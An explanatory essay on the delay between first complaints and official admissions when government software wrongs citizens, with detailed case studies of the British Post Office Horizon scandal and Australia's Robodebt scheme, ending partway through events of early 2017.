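# How long governments take to admit that an automated system is wronging citizens

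## What counts as a first complaint and as an official admission

Governments use computer programs to decide what citizens owe and what they are entitled to, or to prepare such decisions for officials. A program may calculate a benefit, flag a claim as fraudulent, keep a shop's accounts or set a pupil's grade. A fault in such a program usually affects many people at once, and some of them complain. The agency responsible tends to admit the fault later, but the delay varies widely. About nineteen years passed between the first complaints about Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, and the Post Office's public admission. In August 2020, the British government abandoned the grades an algorithm had given England's school-leavers, four days after the pupils received them.

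The spread is just as wide in a larger collection. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) followed 43 disputes in which people made demands of those who build or run AI systems. At least four, including the one over English exam grades, ended in the same year they began. A dispute over the formula Idaho used to set budgets in Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, had run for fourteen years, and the state had still not fully introduced the replacement it had owed since 2017. These disputes all reached the press, the courts or a public database of AI incidents, so they show a range but can't be used to estimate an average.

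A figure such as "nineteen years" also means little until someone has said which two events it lies between.

### Seven dates

Most cases contain seven events that a historian can try to date.

1. *System in use.* The agency begins to apply the program to real people. A pilot counts, since people in a pilot can suffer the fault too.
2. *First complaint.* An affected person complains, appeals or asks for help over the fault that later turns out to be real, and a dated record of it survives.
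3. *First documented internal knowledge.* Someone inside the agency or its supplier writes down that the program or the practice is wrong, perhaps in an email, a test report or a piece of legal advice.
4. *First outside finding.* A court, tribunal, auditor, ombudsman, parliament or newspaper concludes that something was wrong. (An ombudsman is an independent public official who investigates complaints against government bodies and usually cannot compel a remedy.)
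5. *Practice stopped.* The agency no longer applies the faulty method to new cases.
6. *Acknowledgement.* The responsible agency or government states in public, for the first time, that the system or practice itself was wrong, and not only a single decision.
7. *Redress.* Victims start to receive money or restored rights under a general arrangement, as opposed to one refund to one person.

Real cases do not always follow this order. An agency can switch a program off years before it admits anything was wrong, or start repaying people while it still defends what it did. It may also know about the problem before the first complaint, or even before the launch, if a tester or lawyer warned it and it went ahead.

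The date of the first complaint is the least reliable of the seven dates. A call to a helpline leaves a trace only if the clerk logged it and the agency kept the log, so the earliest complaint on record is probably not the first one made. Delays counted from it are therefore minimums. It is also hard to date when an agency knew internally, because the agency holds the papers and outsiders tend to see them only after a court or an inquiry forces their release. If the decisive memo stays hidden, an agency that knew and did nothing will appear not to have known.

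The *acknowledgement delay* is the time from first complaint to acknowledgement. It has two parts. The *detection delay* lasts until someone able to act has evidence of a pattern, and the *acceptance delay* is whatever remains. If C is the date of the first complaint, E the date of that evidence and A the date of the acknowledgement, then

A − C = (E − C) + (A − E).

In practice, E is the date of the first documented internal knowledge or the first outside finding, whichever came earlier, provided the evidence meets two conditions. It has to concern a pattern, so a tribunal decision that cancels one debt for reasons peculiar to one claimant does not set the date. It also has to reach someone with the power to stop the practice or order others to stop it, so a programmer's note in a bug log does not count until a manager reads it. If such a person had the evidence before anyone complained,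 the detection delay is zero and the whole wait is acceptance delay. Deciding who was "able to act" takes judgement, and two careful people could place E a year apart.

It is still worth separating the delay in detecting a problem from the delay in admitting it, because the two have different remedies. Better complaint records and regular inspection can shorten detection, but they do much less to speed up an admission when a minister already knows about the problem and hopes it will go away.

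### Grades of admission

Governments rarely move from denying a problem to admitting it in one step. At a minimum, an agency corrects one decision, by cancelling a debt or restoring a payment, and treats the case as an exception. It may go further and change the practice without comment, through a software update or a new instruction to staff. It may then admit error, which means saying in public that the system or the practice produced wrong results. The furthest step is to admit that it acted unlawfully or to apologise to the people it harmed. An agency that apologises only for "any distress" has acknowledged that people may have been upset, but has not admitted that anything was wrong with the program.

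Pi and colleagues sort their cases on a related scale: relief for individuals, repair or withdrawal of the system, reform of wider policy, and no substantive change. This scale measures what an institution did rather than what it conceded, so its results quite often differ from the grades of admission. In Arkansas, where an algorithm cut home care hours for disabled and elderly people, the state agency granted back pay but resisted both an audit and the withdrawal of the algorithm. Pi and colleagues class this kind of case-by-case exception as a delaying tactic. That seems right for Arkansas, though an agency that corrects one decision may sincerely believe it was the only wrong one.

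Under the definition above, acknowledgement begins when officials admit an error. A lawyer might prefer to count from an admission of unlawfulness, and a family that needs the money might be satisfied with an unannounced fix. The choice changes the measured delay by years in the following invented case, whose timeline is slow but plausible. In March 2010 a regional housing office starts to use a program that treats every child who turns sixteen as having left home, and so cuts the family's rent support. A mother complains in June 2010.

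| Grade of admission | What happens | Date | Delay since the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision corrected | The office restores the mother's support | November 2010 | 5 months |
| Practice changed without comment | An update removes the age rule | January 2013 | 2 years 7 months |
| Error admitted | The minister tells parliament that the program miscounted households | September 2015 | 5 years 3 months |
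| Unlawfulness admitted, with an apology | The government concedes in court that the cuts were unlawful, and apologises | June 2019 | 9 years |

Depending on what counts as an acknowledgement, the office took either five months or nine years. Suppose also that an analyst's memo describing the pattern reached the office's director in April 2012. If the minister's statement counts as the acknowledgement, the detection delay is one year and ten months and the acceptance delay is three years and five months. If only the apology counts, the detection delay is the same, but the acceptance delay is seven years and two months. Someone could make one government look worse than another without using a false date, by counting only the apology in one country and accepting the software update in the other.

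### The route of a complaint

The mother in the invented case would probably begin with the office's helpline. The clerk who answers can see her record and the program's result, but often not the rule that produced it. The clerk can explain the result and log the call, but cannot change the rule. The next step is an internal review, in which a second official in the same agency reads her file and can replace the decision. But reviewers normally work from the same rules as the program, and they read one file at a time. If the fault is in the program's rule, even a conscientious reviewer may repeat it.

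In many countries she can then appeal to a tribunal, a specialised court for disputes with the administration. The tribunal can require the agency to explain its decision and can overturn it. Its ruling binds the agency in her case but usually doesn't change anyone else's. If the agency gives way shortly before the hearing, there may be no ruling, and the tribunal's members never learn how many other people gave up earlier.

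An ombudsman has a wider view because it receives different people's complaints about the same agency, and its staff can normally ask for files and question officials. It can notice a pattern and publish it, but the agency may decline its recommendations.

Legislators also hear from constituents. A single member sees a handful of letters and can put questions to a minister. A committee can often summon witnesses and demand papers, and the legislature as a whole can rewrite the law or withhold money. Journalists can't compel anyone, but they can find other people with the same complaint, which few people on the official route do. Once a newspaper prints one story, readers with the same story write in. A higher court has the strongest powers, because its judges can order the agency to disclose documents, declare a practice unlawful and forbid it. But they have to wait until someone brings a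 case, and a person with a disputed debt of a few hundred pounds seldom has a reason to pay for one.

The people who hear the most complaints therefore have the least power to order changes. Agencies can widen this gap further, and Pi and colleagues give several examples. The Arkansas agency argued that people had to exhaust every administrative remedy before suing, an argument the state's Supreme Court eventually rejected. Idaho claimed that its budget formula was a trade secret. Teachers in Houston could not at first examine the statistical model that rated their work, also because of proprietary secrecy. Arkansas officials also pointed out that some people had gained hours of care under the algorithm, while nearly half had lost a substantial number. A claimant who knows only her own case cannot answer that defence without the agency's data on everyone else.

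### Fire alarms and police patrols

Political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called supervision that relies on complaints "fire-alarm" oversight and contrasted it with "police patrols". In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, looking for departures from the law's goals. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect decisions, accuse the agency and seek a remedy from the agency itself, the courts or the legislature.

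McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the United States Congress had chosen the more efficient way to supervise the administration by relying on complaints rather than patrols. They were replying to scholars who had accused Congress of neglecting that duty. Patrols take up legislators' time, much of it on decisions with nothing wrong in them, and a sample misses most of the decisions that do go wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), which still teaches the distinction to congressional staff, notes that outsiders can watch more of an agency's activity, and in greater depth, than Congress could alone. Student notes on the article, Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, give two further reasons. Statutes state their goals so vaguely that an inspector may not recognise a violation until somebody objects, and an objection identifies who suffered.

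The manual's own example is a success. In 2014, news organisations, including CNN, and the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that veterans had waited a very long time for care at some public hospitals and that some had died while on waiting lists. Members of both parties investigated, and Congress passed a law in response.

The argument for relying on complaints as fire alarms assumes that someone with power will believe a complaint and then want to act on it, but either step can fail.

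Ten years later, McCubbins worked on the problem of belief in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994), which starts from three ways a legislator can learn what an agency is doing. She can look for herself, which takes a lot of effort and defeats much of the purpose of delegating the work. She can ask the agency, whose officials know the answer but may not want to give it. Or she can listen to an informed outsider, which takes little effort, but the outsider may mislead her.

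Their model reduces this to a choice between an agency's proposal *o* and the existing policy *sq*, both points on a line from 0 to 1. The legislator's ideal policy is P, so an outcome X is worth −|X − P| to her. It is worth −|X − F| to the outsider, whose ideal is F. The outsider knows where the proposal lies, but the legislator doesn't, and she may not know F either. She can spend resources to find out, listen to the outsider, do both or do neither before she accepts or rejects the proposal. What she can learn from the outsider depends on what she knows about the outsider's motives. If she still can't tell the agency's helpful actions from its harmful ones, delegating power to the agency amounts to abdicating it, even though she has kept every right to reward and punish.

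Complaints about automated debts do badly in such a model. A person who owes the money and a person who does not would both gain if the agency dropped its claim. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(agency wrong | complaint) = P(agency wrong) × P(complaint | agency wrong) / P(complaint).

If people protest at the same rate whether the agency is right or wrong, an official learns nothing from one protest about which is true. This is probably the most charitable explanation of why officials dismiss early complainants. It becomes less convincing once many strangers describe the same fault in the same detail, because wanting to avoid paying would not make their accounts match.

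The legislature must also be willing to act. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that hearings held after the event do change how American agencies behave, but that Congress is poorly designed to provide such oversight. Feinstein points out that a hearing gets its force from an implied threat that the legislature will impose a sanction. A committee can hold a hearing by itself, but a new law needs the votes of the full legislature, so an agency may judge that it can get through the hearing without changing. McCubbins and Schwartz explain well how a legislature might find out about a fault, which bears on the detection delay. They say less about the acceptance delay, beyond expecting that legislators will find it worthwhile to respond. In 2014 the people on the waiting lists were veterans, whom both parties wanted to help. Legislators have much less incentive to help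 someone whom a government computer has just listed as a debtor or a thief.

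## Post Office Horizon: about nineteen years

The British government owns the Post Office, but self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches. They keep their accounts on a computer system called Horizon, which logs every counter transaction and calculates how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counts the cash and stock. If the count is below Horizon's figure, the branch has a shortfall. A software fault that logged a transaction twice, or lost one, changed Horizon's figure without changing the money in the safe. In 2015, for example, a screen froze while staff were booking an £8,000 cash delivery into a branch at Dalmellington in Scotland. They pressed the key again, Horizon booked the delivery four times, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

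The contract required subpostmasters to make good any loss caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, but the Post Office applied this to every shortfall that Horizon showed. Subpostmasters could not dispute a shortfall on screen, and they had to accept the figure before the branch could trade in the next period. Many paid from their savings. Others declared cash that was not there and hoped the error would correct itself, which allowed the Post Office to charge them with false accounting.

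### One branch at a time, 1999 to 2007

The Post Office installed Horizon between about September 1999 and around the start of 2002, according to the first volume of the final report of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams. Some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, had discovered before the rollout that Horizon could show losses that did not exist. Subpostmasters started to complain almost as soon as they had the system.

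Alan Bates, who later led their campaign, ran a branch in Llandudno in north Wales. In December 2000, within weeks of getting Horizon, he reported a shortfall of more than £6,000. He traced much of it by working through printouts, refused to pay the rest, and told the Post Office that he could not be liable for figures he had no way to check. In 2003 the Post Office ended his contract without giving a reason. The delays below are measured from his December 2000 complaint because it has a firm date.

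By then the Post Office's helpline had received many such calls, and its staff dealt with each one separately. Subpostmasters from all over the country later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having the problem. The staff who said this may have believed it. Callers who were told they were alone had good reason to suspect their own mistakes or theft by someone behind the counter, and wouldn't have thought to look for others with the same problem.

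Records of calls to the Post Office's helpline could have revealed Horizon's faults, as a case in Cleveleys, Lancashire, showed. Julie Wolstenholme repeatedly called the helpline about Horizon in 2000, before the Post Office ended her contract. The Post Office sued her for the return of its equipment, and she counterclaimed. Jason Coyne, an IT expert both sides had agreed on, reviewed the log of some ninety calls. In early 2004 he reported that 63 concerned undoubted system failures and only 13 were requests for guidance. He judged the equipment at her branch clearly defective. Fujitsu disputed his findings, but the Post Office settled that year for about £187,000, on confidential terms, rather than put the question to a judge. So from 2004 some Post Office managers and lawyers had an independent opinion that Horizon had failed at one branch, but the next subpostmaster to go to court did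 not know about it.

Lee Castleton ran a branch in the Yorkshire town of Bridlington, where the accounts showed shortfalls of about £25,000 in the first months of 2004. He rang for help 91 times. The Post Office sued him for the money, and by the trial he could no longer afford a lawyer. The judge held that Castleton had to prove the branch accounts wrong because he had signed them. To do that, he would have needed data held by Fujitsu and technical advice he could not afford. In January 2007 the judge concluded that Horizon had worked properly and the losses were real. Castleton also had to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000, and he went bankrupt. The Post Office could then cite a High Court judgment in its favour when it answered later complaints.

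The Post Office could also point to criminal convictions. Organisations in England and Wales can bring their own prosecutions, and the Post Office had long done so with its own investigators and lawyers. It therefore both claimed the money and decided whether to charge the person who would not or could not pay. Its investigators had little incentive to ask whether the money had ever been missing. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, appeared to be £36,000 short. The Post Office dropped a theft charge against her after she agreed to plead guilty to false accounting, repay the sum and not blame Horizon. To a manager who saw only the outcome, her plea looked like more proof that the system worked, so each wrongful conviction could increase the organisation's confidence in Horizon.

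### What the Post Office knew by 2013

In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and in September it reported that subpostmasters had formed an action group. The group became the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, led by Bates. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* lists the magazine's coverage since 2009. After these first reports, anyone at the Post Office who read the press knew that unconnected people were describing the same fault. Members of Parliament also took up constituents' cases, but ministers generally answered that the accounts of individual branches were an operational matter for the company.

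In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior finance manager at the Post Office, completed an internal paper that responded to the allegations by defending Horizon's integrity. He told the public inquiry that his managing director had asked him for the reasons to have confidence in the system, and the paper mostly gives those reasons. It also argues against commissioning an independent review. Ismay wrote that prosecutors would have to disclose any such review in court, that a sign of doubt would halt every prosecution in progress, and that the Court of Appeal might have to reconsider the cases of people already in prison. These predictions were sound, and they meant that with each new conviction the Post Office had more to lose by checking whether the earlier ones were right.

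That autumn, Fujitsu and Post Office staff met to discuss a fault in the new version, Horizon Online, that had put wrong figures into the accounts of around sixty branches. The meeting note lists possible repairs and the risk that the fault would affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed Horizon's data. In the same weeks, the Post Office was prosecuting Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, for theft. The jury heard nothing about the fault and convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

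In 2012, after pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired an outside firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight. In July 2013 the firm reported that it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems in the software, but also that the Post Office had told it of defects affecting 76 branches. The Post Office emphasised the first finding in public. A week after the report, Simon Clarke, a barrister at a law firm that prosecuted on the Post Office's behalf, privately advised it that Gareth Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer who had vouched for Horizon in several trials, had known of bugs and not told the courts. Clarke thought that Jenkins had no credibility left as an expert witness, and that the Post Office had to review its past cases and consider what it now owed the defendants.

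The Post Office stopped prosecuting in England and Wales that autumn without publicly explaining why, though other prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland carried on. The law firm reviewed the old files, but Misra didn't see Clarke's advice until the end of 2020, even though Jenkins had given evidence at her trial. A mediation scheme for subpostmasters opened in 2013 and seemed to promise an independent examination of each case. In 2015 the Post Office ended the scheme and dismissed Second Sight.

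The Post Office could not claim ignorance, because its legal department had received Clarke's advice about a witness on whom many prosecutions had relied. Some senior people may still have believed that the known bugs were few and already fixed, and the published evidence does not rule that out for every individual.

### Litigation and the date of the admission

The subpostmasters got an admission only after enough of them had come together to share the cost of a lawsuit. About 555 joined a group action against the Post Office, which spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence. During the case, the Post Office conceded that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which it had publicly denied for years. In March 2019 the judge, Sir Peter Fraser, ruled on the contract, largely in the claimants' favour. In response, the Post Office unsuccessfully asked him to stand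 down for apparent bias.

The parties settled on 11 December 2019 for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. In the joint announcement the Post Office accepted that it had got things wrong in its dealings with a number of postmasters, and its new chief executive apologised to those affected. Five days later Fraser delivered his judgment on the software. He found that the original Horizon had not been remotely robust and that its faults could create, and had created, false shortfalls. He said the Post Office's denials amounted to "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

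In October 2020 the Post Office announced it would not oppose 44 of the first 47 appeals against conviction. A Crown Court quashed six convictions that December, and in April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 more, including Hamilton's and Misra's. It held that the trials had been unfair and that prosecuting these people at all had been an affront to justice. The Post Office had resisted the second conclusion in most of the cases. In January 2024 a television drama about Bates caused so much public anger that the government stopped waiting for individual appeals. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* calls unprecedented, quashed most of the remaining convictions that May.

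| Date | What happened | What the Post Office or the government conceded | Delay since Bates's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Settlement of the group action | Wrong dealings with a number of postmasters, with an apology | 19 years |
| October 2020 | The Post Office decides not to oppose most appeals | Those trials were unfair | 19 years 10 months |
| April 2021 | The Court of Appeal quashes 39 convictions | "Historical failings", with a fuller apology | 20 years 4 months |
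| May 2024 | Parliament quashes convictions by statute | Convictions that rested on Horizon were unsafe as a class | 23 years 5 months |

The admission arguably came in 2021, because the announcement of December 2019 does not mention a faulty computer or a wrongful conviction, and a reader could take it as an apology for rudeness. The announcement was also part of a negotiated settlement, and after Fraser's judgment the Post Office stressed that his criticism concerned older versions of Horizon. By April 2021 the Post Office was apologising to people for having prosecuted them.

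December 2019 is still the better date, though only narrowly. Acknowledgement, as defined earlier, requires a public statement that the system or the practice was wrong. The "dealings" in dispute were the Post Office's practice of suspending subpostmasters, demanding money from them and suing them on Horizon's figures, and 555 claimants is far too many for the dispute to have been about a few bad decisions. The statement's wording was the weakest that could qualify. Requiring the word "unlawful", or an apology for the prosecutions, would add between one and four years to the delay.

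It is much harder to say when detection ended and acceptance began. Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report finds that a number of Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or at least should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. It adds that many witnesses were very reluctant to accept this, and that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" for as long as that version was in use. The volume deals with the victims and their compensation, so it does not identify who knew in which year.

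If someone with the power to stop the demands already knew in 2000, the detection delay was zero and all nineteen years were acceptance delay. If detection instead dates from the note about sixty branches in autumn 2010, and the note reached someone senior enough, detection took nearly ten years and acceptance a little over nine. The latest defensible date for detection is July 2013, when Clarke gave the advice. Even counting from then, the Post Office took six years and five months to make an admission, and the action group had already been campaigning in public for almost four years by that date.

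The rest of the inquiry's report should narrow this down. The inquiry began in September 2020. The government made it statutory in June 2021, which gave it the power to compel witnesses, and its hearings ended in December 2024 (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Information sheet for media*). On 8 July 2026, Williams (2026) announced in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that there would be five more volumes, each covering a successive period. He had hoped to finish them within about a year of the first volume but now expected to need "some months" more. Before publishing, he must by law warn the people he intends to criticise and consider their replies. He also decided not to release the volumes one by one, because most of them make sense only together.

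The official account of who knew about Horizon's faults, and when, had not appeared by the end of November 2026, so it will come out at least seven years after the Post Office first admitted wrongdoing. Rowe reported in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that detectives had interviewed twelve suspects under caution and would set out their timetable once the report was published.

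### The presumption that computers work

From the early 2000s, defendants told courts that the computer was wrong. This argument failed partly because English law presumed that the computer was working correctly.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer-produced document from criminal proceedings unless the party relying on it could show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking misuse of the computer had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section without a replacement. According to the Law Gazette, it thought the section served "no useful purpose". Parliament repealed it in 1999, and since 2000 the courts have applied a common-law presumption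 that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time.

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working properly. The prosecution must then prove that it was. But Fujitsu kept the error logs that a subpostmaster could have used to cast doubt on Horizon, and the Post Office decided what to ask Fujitsu for. Defendants who wanted those records had to give a reason for doubting Horizon without having seen the records that contained the best reasons.

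In criticism summarised by Solicitors Journal, the barrister Paul Marshall traces the Law Commission's mistake to a belief that most computer errors are visible to the operator and caused by what the operator typed. Horizon's bugs were often invisible to operators and unrelated to what they typed. The Post Office also contributed to the change. GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* reports that barristers at the inquiry brought up a 1995 letter in which the Post Office supported relaxing the rule during the Law Commission's consultation. Because the letter predates Horizon by four years, it is evidence that the Post Office, a frequent prosecutor, wanted easier prosecutions, but not that anyone was planning to hide Horizon's faults.

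Section 69 might not have prevented the first convictions, but it would have given defence lawyers a regular chance to ask the question that Coyne had asked in Cleveleys. In its press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice suggested that the presumption was not the main problem. It blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and pointed out that no rule about computers can stop a party from misleading a court. This argument has some merit, since courts had come to accept fairly thin proof under section 69. In 1993 the House of Lords held that a store detective who knew how the shop's tills worked could vouch for them. Fujitsu employees would probably have vouched for Horizon, as they did in standard witness statements long after the repeal. But a person who signs an assurance can be cross-examined on it, and a Fujitsu engineer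 who had to swear in every case that Horizon was working would have had to think about the bugs he knew of.

Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for views between January and April 2025. It proposed to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or a fraud detector's output, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, was still asking what the consultation had produced. She moved an amendment to bring back section 69 and then withdrew it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) briefing from JUSTICE, a law reform charity, supported the amendment. Later that month another minister, Lord Stockwood, spoke of work to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister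 hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

Successive governments have objected that so many prosecutions now involve computer evidence that a duty to prove every device reliable would cause long delays. In a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked how such evidence could stay above the law if it is everywhere. Experience abroad also counts against the objection. In March 2026 Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for Hamilton as her MP, read out comparisons that the minister had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. He observed that criminal courts in these countries had not ground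 to a halt.

In that debate Chakrabarti proposed a milder version, under which courts would admit unchallenged computer evidence as before but would have to be satisfied that challenged evidence was reliable. Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister, Baroness Levitt, was determined to act, but through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, rather than a new statute. Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment as well, according to Parallel Parliament, and said she trusted the minister to keep going. Arbuthnot remarked that in the meantime the law would still treat computer evidence as reliable "even though we know that it often is not".

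### Capture, the system before Horizon

Before Horizon, another accounting program, Capture, also got subpostmasters into trouble. Some branches used it from 1992 to 2000, running it from floppy disks on a single computer. In 2024 the consultants Kroll concluded that it was probably faulty too, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*. The government opened a compensation scheme for Capture users in October 2025. It is uncertain how long acknowledgement took, because there is no reliable date for the first complaint about Capture, but Kroll's report came at least twenty-four years after the program was last used.

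Capture is also relevant to the argument about section 69, which was in force for almost all the time the program was in use. If the appeal judges find the Capture convictions unsafe, the old rule failed to prevent them. That would suggest that bringing section 69 back word for word might achieve less than its supporters hope, though it would not make the present presumption a good one.

The Post Office has been slower than the government to give way. Lord Beamish, who as an MP helped to bring Capture to light, told the Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had at first claimed to have no information about the program, but had since found grounds to oppose the first Capture appeal. The woman whose conviction was at issue had died, and her elderly widower was still waiting. According to Parallel Parliament, Beamish thought there were fewer than thirty such cases and wanted the convictions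 set aside together, as Parliament had done for Horizon. In June, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026), an influential group told the Post Office there was a clear case that the convictions were unsafe. A headline in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* suggests that a third Capture conviction was on its way to the appeal court by mid-November.

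On 21 October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon, as a parliamentary committee had recommended. The investigator is to establish what other applications there were and what effect they may have had. *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, the announcement from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, also set deadlines for new claims of 31 March 2027 for Capture users and 31 July 2027 for people with Horizon convictions. By the end of September 2026 the Horizon schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, and the Capture scheme had paid just over £9 million.

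## Robodebt: about three years after the public outcry

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government demanded money back from current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. The Department of Human Services ran it through Centrelink, its office for benefit payments. Unlike Horizon, Robodebt already has an official account of who knew what and when, from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under the retired judge Catherine Holmes. The commission reported less than eleven months after the government set it up. It obtained more than 900,000 documents, according to *Justice for Robodebt* by its senior barrister, Greggery (2023).

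### How averaging created debts

Australian law bases a person's benefit for each fortnight on what they earned in that fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings every two weeks. Employers told the Tax Office how much they had paid someone over a year. The scheme's program compared the two records and sent the recipient a request to explain any difference. If the recipient did not answer, or gave no satisfactory explanation, the program spread the employer's total evenly over the period it covered.

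Take a woman who earns $1,000 a fortnight from July to December, $13,000 in all, and then loses her job. From January to June she claims a benefit and truthfully reports that she earns nothing. Her employer has given the whole financial year as the period of employment. The program divides $13,000 by 26 fortnights and assumes that she earned $500 in every one of them, including the thirteen in which she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 (a simplified version of the real rules), the program concludes that Centrelink overpaid her by

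0.5 × ($500 − $100) × 13 = $2,600.

She owes nothing, but in the scheme's early years the department could add a 10 per cent penalty to the alleged debt. If the employer had entered her dates as July to December, the program would have spread the money over the right thirteen fortnights and found no debt. The result could therefore depend on how carefully a payroll clerk had filled in a form several years earlier.

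Averaging is accurate for someone whose pay never varies, but many people need a benefit because their work is irregular. When Human Services tested averaging in 2014, just over 95 per cent of the debts it calculated that way differed from the amount that staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Elea Wurth, a Deloitte partner who examined the program for the Royal Commission, found that it used no artificial intelligence, only fixed rules that stayed in place until a person changed them, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023).

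### From the first legal advice to the outcry, 2014 to 2016

The idea came from a branch of Human Services whose managers wanted it to check many more payments. In June 2014 the branch's officials wrote that the law was no obstacle, because a section of the Social Security Act allowed averaging. They had misread the section, which allowed it only in specific circumstances. In October they described the plan to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and knew the legislation better. That department's own lawyers advised that a debt calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. The lawyers' magazine LSJ dates their advice to November 2014.

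Social Services passed on the objection in January 2015. In February Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed a brief that mentioned a need to change the law. That would have been difficult, since the government needed votes from outside its own ranks in the Senate and had other bills waiting there. The proposal that reached Cabinet's budget committee on 25 March did not mention averaging. It stated that the plan needed no change in the law and that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the proposal no longer mentioned a need to change the law. Morrison had testified that officials told him averaging was an established practice, but the Commission rejected that evidence as untrue.

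Human Services then ran a pilot. It began in April 2015 according to the outline of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, while the Attorney-General's Department dates it to May and June. The pilot covered 1,000 recipients in a first phase and 1,600 in a second, and about 60 per cent of them never responded. The budget costings were based on a far higher response rate. The Commission concluded that, at full scale, 60 per cent of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the department's secretary, its most senior official, but a manager decided not to send it.

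From 1 July 2015, staff did the reviews by hand while programmers finished the online version. In early 2016, compliance officer Colleen Taylor warned her supervisor and then her directors that the process could not find the information needed to calculate a debt properly. The online system went live on 11 July 2016. LSJ reports that in the weeks before Christmas, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

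Rosemary Gay, a retired bookkeeper who had kept every payslip, received a notice for more than $64,000 in September 2016. Eltham recounts in *Robodebt was both a crime and a preventable disaster* that she reasoned the debt could not be right, because Centrelink would have had to pay her far more than it ever had. After months of phone calls the department cut the debt to $6,680, and after another reassessment to $120. Four years after the first notice it told her that she owed nothing, but each of these corrections applied only to her.

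In December 2016 stories like hers filled newspapers and social media. That month Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, promoted the scheme on television. Moynihan's *Robodebt* quotes him telling people with debts, "We will find you, we will track you down", and warning that they might end up in prison.

### The government's defence in 2017

Ministers and officials gave critics much the same answer for the next three years. They said that the department had always averaged income and that nothing had changed in how it assessed earnings or calculated debts. It averaged only as a last resort, they said, when a recipient had not taken the chance to provide better evidence. Their underlying argument was that a government has a duty to recover taxpayers' money from people who were not entitled to it.

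Part of this was true, since officials had averaged incomes before 2015. But the Royal Commission found that they had done so relatively rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the person's pay had been steady. A compliance officer used to read the file and could require an employer to supply details. Under Robodebt, the tax record was enough unless the recipient disproved it, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier that nobody had told them to keep. Averaging was a "last resort" only in the sense that it came last in the procedure. After the pilot, Human Services had reason to expect to use it in more than half of all reviews.

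The department also denied that its letters had an error rate. Figures it had released showed that about 80 per cent of the letters from the second half of 2016 ended in a debt, and critics took the other 20 per cent as the error rate. Neither number measured accuracy, since the 80 per cent included any false debt that stood because the recipient never replied.

On 6 January 2017 an acting secretary of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The department had not obtained any before then. The Commission found that the permanent secretary, Kathryn Campbell, told officials to stop work on the request after she returned from leave, because she feared that the advice might show the scheme was unlawful. On 23 January one of the department's lawyers nevertheless told its chief counsel that, in his view, the legislation did not permit debts based on averaging. Two days later Campbell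 assured staff by email that nothing had changed. Taylor replied that this was misleading, and by Greggery's account the department practically ignored her.

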